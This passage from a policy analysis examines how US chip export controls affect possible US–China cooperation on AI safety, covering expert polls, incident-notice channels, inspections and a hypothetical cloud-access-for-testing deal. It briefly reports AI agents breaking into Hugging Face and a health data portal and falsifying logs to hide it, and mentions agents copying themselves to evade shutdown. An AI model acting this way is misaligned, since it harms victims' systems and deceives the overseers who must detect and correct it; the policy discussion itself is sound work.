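The memo's other safety argument is that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies may rush out models without careful testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos while it was ahead fits this account, but it is a single case. No one has compared how thoroughly companies test their models with large and small leads over China.

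American companies also race each other. A lead of 18 months over DeepSeek would not stop OpenAI from worrying about Google. Amodei effectively conceded this in his September essay when he asked American companies to coordinate their pace. The May memo describes a scenario in which the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and American AI is adopted rapidly across the economy. The memo does not commit any company to using the lead for testing.

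The risk of losing control of AI depends more on the most capable systems than on the most easily obtained ones, because a system must be very capable before it can evade the people running it. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a loss-of-control accident is most likely to happen there. The controls make one less likely in China, but only for a time, because developers can train better models on their existing chips each year as methods improve.

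Critics think the controls may even add to the danger by pushing Chinese developers towards models that are cheap to run and easy to copy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article on the site that hosts many of these models, argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations Chinese developers have published openly. This is plausible, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the model and let them run it on their own machines, but criminals can then run it too.

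It is well established that Chinese open models are cheap and widely used, but the claim that the controls caused this is an inference from timing. Lohn offers another explanation, that China uses free models to win users and weaken the market for American ones. China would have that reason with or without a chip shortage. According to Anthropic's memo, Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models to themselves, even though chips remain scarce.

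Another objection is that a shortage leaves Chinese companies with less compute for safety research. This is possible, but no one has measured it, and the available evidence gives it little support. Concordia AI's later count found that five of ten Chinese developers had published safety results, a higher proportion than in Anthropic's older figure, although the two lists of companies differ. Publishing results needs no chips, and testing whether a model refuses malicious requests usually takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. Weak incentives therefore explain the 94 per cent figure better than a lack of hardware.

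A stronger objection is that the controls leave American officials knowing less about Chinese work. A Chinese company that rents chips from an American cloud provider leaves records of how much compute it used. If the November 2026 rule drives the company into Huawei's data centres in China, such records will be much harder for American officials to get. A company that trains on smuggled chips has to hide where it trains, and would be reluctant to report an accident there.

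Outsiders can still learn a lot. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as CAISI and AISI did. But outsiders cannot tell from a count of chips what a laboratory is building, and they will learn less from testing if Chinese companies publish fewer of their best models. For this reason ChinaTalk, which supports tighter enforcement, wants Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers, even if those customers are then allowed to keep renting.

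## What experts judge possible while the controls stay

The judgements of people who have negotiated with China or worked on AI safety are the best evidence of which safety measures the two governments could agree on while the controls stay. Estimates of Chinese compute cannot show this. These judgements are informed, but researchers have rarely collected them systematically, and the most direct attempt covers only thirteen people.

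### A poll of thirteen people

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Everyone scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it, and for value, meaning its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

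Both groups thought cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made their statement in Lima. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries rely on. The people from unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

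Four topics came out best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align. All three concern misuse. None of the four is mainly about an AI system escaping its operators' control. That same month, however, the presidents agreed on an incident channel that seems best suited to such a case.

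The samples are tiny, and Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a topic past the middle of the scale, so small differences between topics mean little. The gap between the groups is more believable because it ran in the same direction on nearly every topic, but it does not show which group was right. Former officials have watched agreements with China fail, while people who take part in unofficial talks presumably believe that talking helps. The poll also had no group of Chinese officials, whose consent any agreement would need.

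Kimmel's study also doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls. Participants rated each topic given everything that can go wrong between the two countries, such as a crisis over Taiwan or an unanswered hotline. To measure the effect of the controls, Kimmel would have had to ask for a second rating that assumed Washington had eased them.

### Topics on which the two countries already agree

Some of Kimmel's topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In that paper, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents, and set aside topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions.

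They then suggested a forum for each kind of topic. Official talks would cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. Governments and companies would discuss technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Industry groups would bring in Chinese companies to work on content provenance, which means recording where an image or text came from. Unofficial talks would cover newer approaches to safety.

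The study is good evidence that negotiators would have some common ground to start from. But similar wording can hide different aims, as the two meanings of *anquan* show. The researchers left out topics linked to existing tensions, so they found what the two countries could discuss without running into disputes such as the one over chips, but not what those disputes prevent. The poll supports their choice of non-state actors as a topic, though it is not fully independent because Kimmel drew on their list.

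Some Chinese experts also favour small steps. In May 2026, AI Safety in China quoted a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy who called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred exchanges on testing, exercises in which each side works through an imagined accident, and a way to communicate about real ones. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

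### When a safety method also helps a competitor

Bucknall and colleagues considered the risks of rivals working together on technical safety. They asked whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities (either everywhere or mainly in the rival country), leak sensitive information, or give someone a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

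The experts judged verification research and work on shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly records what both sides already know. A method for checking how much compute a developer used can confirm the developer's claim without improving the model.

Evaluations are riskier because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. But the risk depends on the subject, because a test for biased answers would reveal much less than a test of hacking skills. These are the researchers' own technical judgements, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of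 each area.

RAND applies this worry to the chip controls, comparing safety research to "seatbelts and brakes" that could help Chinese developers drive faster. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works internally. Researchers pursue it largely to check that models are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to developers with few chips, so sharing safety research could offset some of the controls' effect. Chinese researchers would probably make many of the same discoveries eventually, but RAND thinks even a delay of months could matter.

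Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes judging exchanges by weighing gains in safety against gains in capability. He thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If an exchange looked too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also thinks some advances in safety may come from China.

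Shanghai AI Lab has already developed evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). American experts give away less by discussing testing methods when Chinese laboratories already have their own.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. If a shared safety method let Chinese developers get 2 per cent more out of their chips, that would be like giving them 56,000 more H100s, about half of what Washington licensed a single Chinese company to buy in H200s. But a new design that halved the compute needed for a given model would be like adding another 2.8 million. Sheehan's test is useful for a finished method whose side effects developers have measured. It is less useful for open-ended research, where nobody can say beforehand whether a discovery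 will lead to the small gain or the large one. RAND's caution makes more sense for that kind of research.

Some research also carries less risk. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends discussing methods that do little to make models more capable, such as detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally or training it not to seek excessive influence.

### Five forms of cooperation

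How much trust a form of cooperation needs is a separate question from how directly it touches the chip controls. The table starts with the form that touches the controls least.

| Form of cooperation | Trust needed | Contact with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity limits on models | Moderate, because outsiders can test released models | Almost none |
| Exchanging testing methods | Little for general approaches, a lot for detailed tests | Indirect, if the methods help developers who have few chips |
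| Incident notices | Moderate, because the sender has to reveal a failure | Partial, because a notice may show where a company rents chips |
| Joint research | Varies with access to each other's models and machines | Direct if Chinese partners use restricted chips or technology |
| Inspection of compute | The most | Direct, because inspectors see which chips a company has |

Biosecurity limits include leaving dangerous biological data out of training and teaching a model to refuse certain requests. Each government could impose them on its own developers without disclosing anything about chips. Foreign testers could check the released models, as American and British testers have done with DeepSeek's. The limits would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because users can retrain the models to remove the refusals. Like other rules on open models, the limits might burden China more than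 the United States, though for reasons unrelated to the export controls.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign source of co-authors on American AI safety papers. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show whether the controls affected co-authorship. American researchers have to consider export rules before they share some kinds of technology. These rules would matter most for a joint computing cluster, because the November 2026 limit on renting compute to Chinese companies could apply to it.

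Inspections are the hardest case. Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification favourably, but sending inspectors into data centres is much more sensitive than developing the methods they would use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about a third of China's compute, so inspectors in Chinese data centres might find evidence that American prosecutors could use. Washington would find it difficult to ignore evidence of crimes under its own law, even if it had promised Beijing that it would.

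Equipment that reported only the total compute used, without identifying the chips, would reduce this problem. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for verification hardware that does not depend on the AI chip's design, but they say methods for verifying compute are at an early stage. The controls therefore directly obstruct inspections, but matter much less for biosecurity limits or general discussions of testing.

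### What an incident notice would reveal

In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. An incident channel between the US and China would have to deal with cases like these.

If a Chinese company were testing an agent on rented servers in Malaysia and the agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials could not warn anyone until the company told them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of reporting, so Beijing has experience to build on.

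Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other government. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts a hospital down. An agent that only copied the hospital's patient records would meet Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's, so Chinese officials could decide not to report it without clearly breaking the agreement.

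The two governments would also need a fast, reliable way to reach each other. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that setting up a call on the existing military telephone line requires 48 hours' notice, while an AI agent could copy itself to another server in minutes. Calls on the older Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001.

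A notice would first have to convey that the intrusion was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other of this. To stop the agent, the hospital would also need to know the addresses of the servers it was using, the accounts it controlled and the flaws it had exploited. American officials could check much of this against the hospital's own records rather than take the notice on trust, but they would have no comparable way to learn about incidents China chose not to report.

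The server addresses could also lead BIS to the data centre in Malaysia, and BIS might then ask whether the operator was renting Chinese companies more compute than the November rule allows. In the first few days, the hospital would have little use for the type of chip, the size of the model or how the company trained it. The two governments could therefore agree on a standard notice that left these details out, which would remove much of the sender's risk. The notice would still have to include the addresses, unless China had already made sure that the agent was shut down and no copies remained.

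A warning also carries risks unrelated to chips. If it described a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed, the government receiving the warning could use the flaw for hacking. American officials would worry about this just as much if an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital.

Chinese officials have some reason to expect that Washington would exploit what it learned. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was one of the former officials Chow quoted in defence of the talks. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

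Bessent left chip controls out of the alert system he proposed in New York on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The omission keeps negotiators from arguing about chips while they design the channel, but it leaves open what BIS may do with a notice. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

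Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue partly modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. They found that such talks can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some benefit in taking part. Regular meetings would let specialists agree on what an incident notice should contain before either side had to send one. But China broke off the maritime talks, along with other contacts, over Taiwan in 2022, so an unrelated dispute can halt even a narrow technical forum.

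### What unofficial talks have achieved

Unofficial talks have continued throughout the controls. Concordia AI counts twelve between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. One of the longest-running, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began about three years before the first package of chip controls. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. He says both countries worry about non-state actors using AI for biological attacks or hacking, the same kind of danger that scored well in Kimmel's poll.

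The clearest results of these talks are shared statements. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Lawfare, an American legal publication. A later meeting in the series identified verification as an area for joint research. In October 2025, former officials and experts discussed semiconductors in Beijing at the eighth meeting of a separate series and still produced a consensus document, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

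In 2026 the unofficial contacts moved closer to the official agenda. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American researchers travelled to China about two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing in August, with AI on the agenda. "Track 1.5" dialogues include both officials and people from outside government.

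It is harder to show that any of this changed official policy. Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings talks, proposed emergency contact points three weeks before the presidents agreed on the incident channel. That makes some influence plausible, but Bessent and his officials could have reached the same idea after the OpenAI incidents. Edelman claims only that unofficial talks let people explore where policies might overlap while their governments remain free to disown the results.

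IAPS warns that participants in the talks might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or unintentionally reveal what their own country's systems can do. The talks also cannot make up for unprepared officials. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who works with Edelman, calls the Geneva round of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that weak capacity in the two governments may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust.

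If they are right, better preparation would improve the talks even if the controls stayed the same. McGuire is more pessimistic, and told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. If he is right that China resists limits because it expects to catch up, easing the controls could increase that resistance by narrowing the gap. Chan thinks Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead, which would be another reason for Washington to keep the controls. Bucknall and colleagues say the controls have affected cooperation between the governments, but don't estimate by how much.

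## Whether an agreement would require easing the controls

American analysts who favour AI talks with China disagree about what Washington should do with the chip controls. Some would leave the controls out of the talks, some would tighten them to make Beijing more willing to compromise, and a few would give them up in exchange for an agreement. They also have different agreements in mind, and a government might make large concessions to get limits on how China trains its models but none to get a telephone hotline.

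### Keeping chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the AI talks should be regular exchanges between specialists from both governments, not a negotiation. The specialists would explain how they test models for help with hacking or weapons and compare ways of reducing the danger. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's, an approach they credit to Sheehan. Because the two sides would not be bargaining, they would not have to decide whether to ease the controls. Any talks about the controls would take place separately.

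They take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their model. They think Biden and Xi each wanted humans to decide whether to launch, whatever the other country did. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce that position.

MacCarthy and Schonander also say Washington should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to press China to give up open-weight models. This restraint matters more than keeping chips off the agenda, because many Chinese critics suspect that the talks themselves are a tool of containment. That suspicion would remain if American officials never mentioned chips but asked for limits that fell mainly on Chinese companies.

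Kimmel's poll gives the approach some support. Specialists could discuss the topics his participants rated highest, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons, without discussing chips. The Soviet precedent also supports it, since arms talks continued after Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement in 1975.

Acting in parallel is weak because each government does only what it would have done anyway. If a precaution is expensive, such as delaying a model while a foreign rival sells its own, each side will want assurance that the other is taking it too. MacCarthy and Schonander partly accept this, and say that red lines and limits on releases might follow once the two sides trust each other more. They do not explain how officials would move from sharing good practice to accepting expensive precautions.

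### Tightening the controls first

McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, but he would tighten them at the same time. He sees three choices for Washington. It could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope China keeps its promises. It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole and widening the American lead.

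He argues that China will refuse any real limit while it thinks it can catch up. If China fell far behind and feared what American models could do to it, it would have reason to want limits on both countries, even if those on the United States were modest. It would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate. According to the news site Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States work out the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

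McGuire thinks any agreement reached under present conditions would be impossible to verify, yet his plan relies on China's fear of getting caught. More capable models might help analysts find hidden training runs in satellite images or intercepted messages, but he does not explain how. A longer US lead would also not give inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

But nuclear history also suggests that countries resist limits while they are behind. Moscow accepted limits on missile launchers when it had nearly caught up, and China has refused limits on its nuclear forces partly because it is behind. McGuire could reply that a small nuclear force still deters an attack, while a second-rate AI model may not protect anyone. Even so, his plan depends on Washington offering to limit its own models when its lead is longest and it has the least reason to do so.

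China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, summarises three conditions that the political scientist William Norris set for economic pressure to work. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Chips probably meet the first condition, although China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. They meet the second less well each year. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) said that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running finished models. The third depends on the terms of the agreement. China could accept a requirement to report accidents, but it could hardly accept a limit on training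 that stopped it from catching up.

A wider US lead in compute may also not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would double the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio would rise to 17 if Chinese chipmakers struggled, but fall to 5 if they did well. Strict enforcement could therefore give Washington more leverage for a few years, but Beijing would have reason to wait if Chinese chipmaking were doing well.

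Anthropic's May memo called for tighter controls and described deeper engagement on safety as a likely result. Paul Triolo objected that Anthropic had not explained how such engagement would survive "sharper competitive denial", and that publicly tying Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder.

Beijing has attended AI meetings days after new controls, which counts against predictions of a boycott but not against Triolo's prediction that technical talks would get worse. A Chinese engineer can attend and only repeat what the company has already published. Neither government has released minutes of the talks, so outsiders cannot tell whether tighter controls have already had this effect.

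### Easing the controls in return for a pact

Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety. In an interview with The Wire China, quoted by Domino Theory, he called the controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. On this view, the United States would be giving up a policy that achieves little and antagonises the country whose help it most needs.

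Lawfare supports part of his premise, calling the chip controls a "cautionary tale" because the gap between the two countries' models narrowed during three years of tightening. It adds that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures reflect low prices as well as ability, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

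If Mallaby is right that the controls have little effect, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that the controls can hold China back: smuggling has undermined enforcement, and the policy focuses on hardware, which AI progress no longer depends on as much as it once did.

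David Feith disagreed in testimony to Congress in June 2026, which the Hudson Institute published. He called compute China's main chokepoint and cited leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who had publicly described a lack of advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. If Feith is right, the controls are valuable enough that Washington should hesitate to trade them. An exchange makes sense only for goods that matter more to China than withholding them matters to the United States, or that the United States can take back.

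The satellite exchanges of the 1990s are another warning for Mallaby, because Washington eased its restrictions before it was clear what China had promised. If Beijing learned that it could get chips by refusing safety talks, it would have a reason to refuse again.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any deal that trades chips for safety and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks the two countries can now have a useful conversation without one because China takes extreme risks more seriously than before and has begun to test for them. He proposes that they discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. Developers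 would advise officials on what was safe to share.

Singer and Mallaby disagree less than they appear to. Singer proposes talks that would require very little of China, so Washington would not need to offer concessions to get them. Mallaby wants a pact, and presumably one that would bind China more tightly. Singer's evidence that Chinese laboratories are testing for extreme risks does not show that Beijing would accept such a pact without concessions.

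### What Beijing has asked for

The closest thing to a Chinese list of conditions appeared in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the post is widely viewed as a signal of Beijing's terms. The first condition was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for Washington to show that its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The post suggested that Washington investigate companies such as Anthropic and submit them to outside audits.

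The American think tank considers the second condition mostly met. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of leading developers from January 2028. Washington had also restricted some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones from its voluntary framework for new models. The think tank's assessment is generous, since the administration kept that framework secret.

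American companies have since moved a little closer. The White House announced on 3 December that the signatories of President Trump's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, but an American negotiator could now cite them.

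No known public Chinese proposal makes easing the chip controls a condition for a safety agreement. The CCTV post doesn't, and neither do the terms published by Cai, Xiao and the Fudan writers. Beijing may have raised the idea in private. McGuire writes of Chinese requests to loosen the controls, and Singer says that trading chips for safety was "rejected in 2024", although he does not say who proposed it. CCTV's first condition could also cover the controls indirectly, because a Chinese official could argue that many of them are about competition. And since Washington has not publicly asked Beijing for anything demanding, Beijing has had no occasion to say what it would want in return.

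### What different agreements would need

The case for easing is different for each kind of commitment.

| Agreement | What China would give up | Is easing needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Some secrecy about accidents and testing | No |
| Testing before release | Time, and some control over the results | Not for tests at home, but it could help with outside checks |
| Limits on open-weight models | A main way for its companies to win users | Helpful, particularly compute for running models |
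| Caps on training compute | Possibly its chance to catch up | Probably, or at least a promise not to tighten |

The controls were already in force when Beijing agreed to exchange information. A promise not to use accident warnings to enforce the chip rules would do more to make Chinese officials candid than extra chips, which would do little.

Testing before release would also require little from Washington. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, notes that China already reviews AI models for content before they reach the public and could easily adapt these reviews to other dangers. Beijing has its own reasons to stop a Chinese model from helping criminals attack Chinese banks. It would be more reluctant to let foreigners repeat the tests before release, and an incentive could help with that.

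MacCarthy proposes using access to the American market as the incentive. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test all models against them. Washington would then bar cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open-weight models that had not passed. This would not require the US to ease its chip controls or China to sign an agreement. But a criminal could download an uncertified model from a site in another country, and Beijing might see the rule as another attempt to exclude China unless American models had to pass the same tests.

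China would give up more by accepting limits on open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering China more powerful chips in return for such limits, and warn that Beijing would see pressure to accept them as an attempt to make its companies less competitive. But MacCarthy also reports that Beijing is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, because it fears that Americans could use them to attack Chinese networks. If so, Washington might make a concession in return for something Beijing was about to do anyway.

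Easing could still make such limits more practical. If a shortage of chips leads some Chinese developers to publish their models, as critics of the controls argue, then renting those developers chips to serve their customers would make it easier for them to keep the models closed. In the other cases, easing would mainly be a reward.

Caps on training compute are the hardest case. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 2. If both countries froze their runs, China's would stay at a fifth the size of America's. An equal cap of 10 units would let Chinese runs grow fivefold while American ones stood still. China might like the equal cap, but if the chip controls kept Chinese companies from reaching 10 units, the cap would amount to a freeze. China would therefore probably want more chips, or at least a promise that the United States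 would not tighten the controls.

The United States would object to an equal cap for the opposite reason. On 8 September Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Some supporters of tighter controls also think the United States can slow down only if China does too. Any cap would also need inspectors, who might find smuggled chips. A promise not to prosecute the smugglers would be one way of easing the controls.

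### A worked exchange: cloud access for testing

In a hypothetical narrow deal, Washington might let American cloud companies rent the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, in data centres outside China, to a few named Chinese developers. In return, the developers would test whether every major model could help with hacking or biological weapons, share the results, and give testers from a third country 30 days with each model before release.

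The offer is modest, as it would restore about a tenth of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were already renting abroad by ChinaTalk's median estimate. Even a tenth would be valuable, though, because the November rule requires a licence for renting on anything like this scale. The Institute for Progress had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

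BIS would license the data centres, and the cloud companies would report how many chips each developer used and for how long, without needing to see the models. The third-country testers would check the developers' results before release, and anyone could check them again afterwards if the developer published the model. Developers often update models after release, so a major update would require new tests. The Carnegie Endowment notes that controls on cloud access depend on their scope, how well the enforcement technology works, and what counts as an export. The two governments would have to settle the same questions, beginning with whether a developer's foreign subsidiary counts as the developer.

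The main advantage of renting chips over selling them is that Washington could cut off access. Suppose a developer trained a model for three months and released it untested, and Washington took another month to notice and end the rental. The developer would have had the chips for four months. If it had bought them and they lasted five years, it would have had them for 60 months, so renting would expose about a fifteenth as much compute to a single breach. Starting with 25,000 chips and adding more each quarter would lower the risk further. But Washington could not take back a model already trained and copied to China.

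China could also withdraw by ending the tests, but it could not take back the results it had already shared. Because both sides would have something to lose each month, this exchange would be more likely to last than one in which either side delivers everything first.

Either side could still undermine the arrangement. A Chinese developer could rent American chips for the models it submits for testing and train a more dangerous one on Huawei chips at home. The commitment would therefore have to cover all of a developer's major models, wherever it trained them, but outsiders would struggle to detect a model it never released. On the American side, intelligence agencies could misuse the cloud companies' records, or BIS could use them to choose its next targets.

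The companies in the middle would have a reason to be lenient with paying customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others for comments and passed their position to US agencies, according to a House committee's summary of the Nvidia lawyer's testimony. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the proposed changes. Reuters also reported that a Chinese university on a US blacklist, which has close military ties, had bought H200s in October. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had warned that the H200 decision replaced strict exclusion with "managed access" and raised immediate questions about enforcement.

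Beijing might not want the deal. It kept most H200s out of the mainland to protect its own chipmakers, and it could also order developers to stop using American clouds. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the assumption in Washington that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology. Silicon Ranch, who proposed monitored cloud access, expects the Chinese state or companies to find it condescending. Still, Beijing tolerated large-scale renting of chips abroad, which suggests it objects less to rented chips than to imported ones.

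Rhodium Group has estimated how much of its compute lead the United States might lose under a much larger version. If Washington sent Chinese demand for rented compute to the big American cloud companies, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 in 2030 if Chinese chipmakers struggled, or 3 if they did well. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would be 17 if they struggled and 5 if they did well. The deal would therefore take away much of the American lead in the first case and fairly little in the second. Beijing would want the deal most in the first case, when Washington would give up the most, and neither government knows yet how well Chinese chipmakers will do.

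Rhodium Group also says that stopping smuggling and unregulated renting is essential in both scenarios. If Chinese developers could rent chips elsewhere without testing, they would have no reason to accept the conditions. Washington would therefore have to enforce the November rule strictly to make a licensed exception worth having.

### Whether Washington could keep a promise to ease

A president can ease many of the controls alone, because BIS writes the rules and grants the licences, but disagreement among his own officials makes this difficult. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department spent months stalling a blacklisting of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chips for China, despite pressure from Bessent. The department listed the company on 23 November, after a scandal broke over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,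 and a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials suspected the former executive of working for China, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On 1 December, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Within a month, Chinese officials therefore saw Washington limit rented compute, Nvidia lose its most prominent opponent of the controls, and the president help bring him back.

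The elections on 3 November make any easing of the controls less likely to last. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate, and will control both from January. Members of both parties want tighter controls. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bills had not become law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

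The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres, which could rule out the cloud exchange unless Congress allowed an exception. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to come with a way to track their location or monitor stocks of them. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment after a period of negotiation with allies.

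An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act would also have let Congress block individual licences. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales, and Congress could stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Given the election results, Democrats would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override it. This power would therefore restrain a president less than the outright ban, which he could lift only with another act of Congress.

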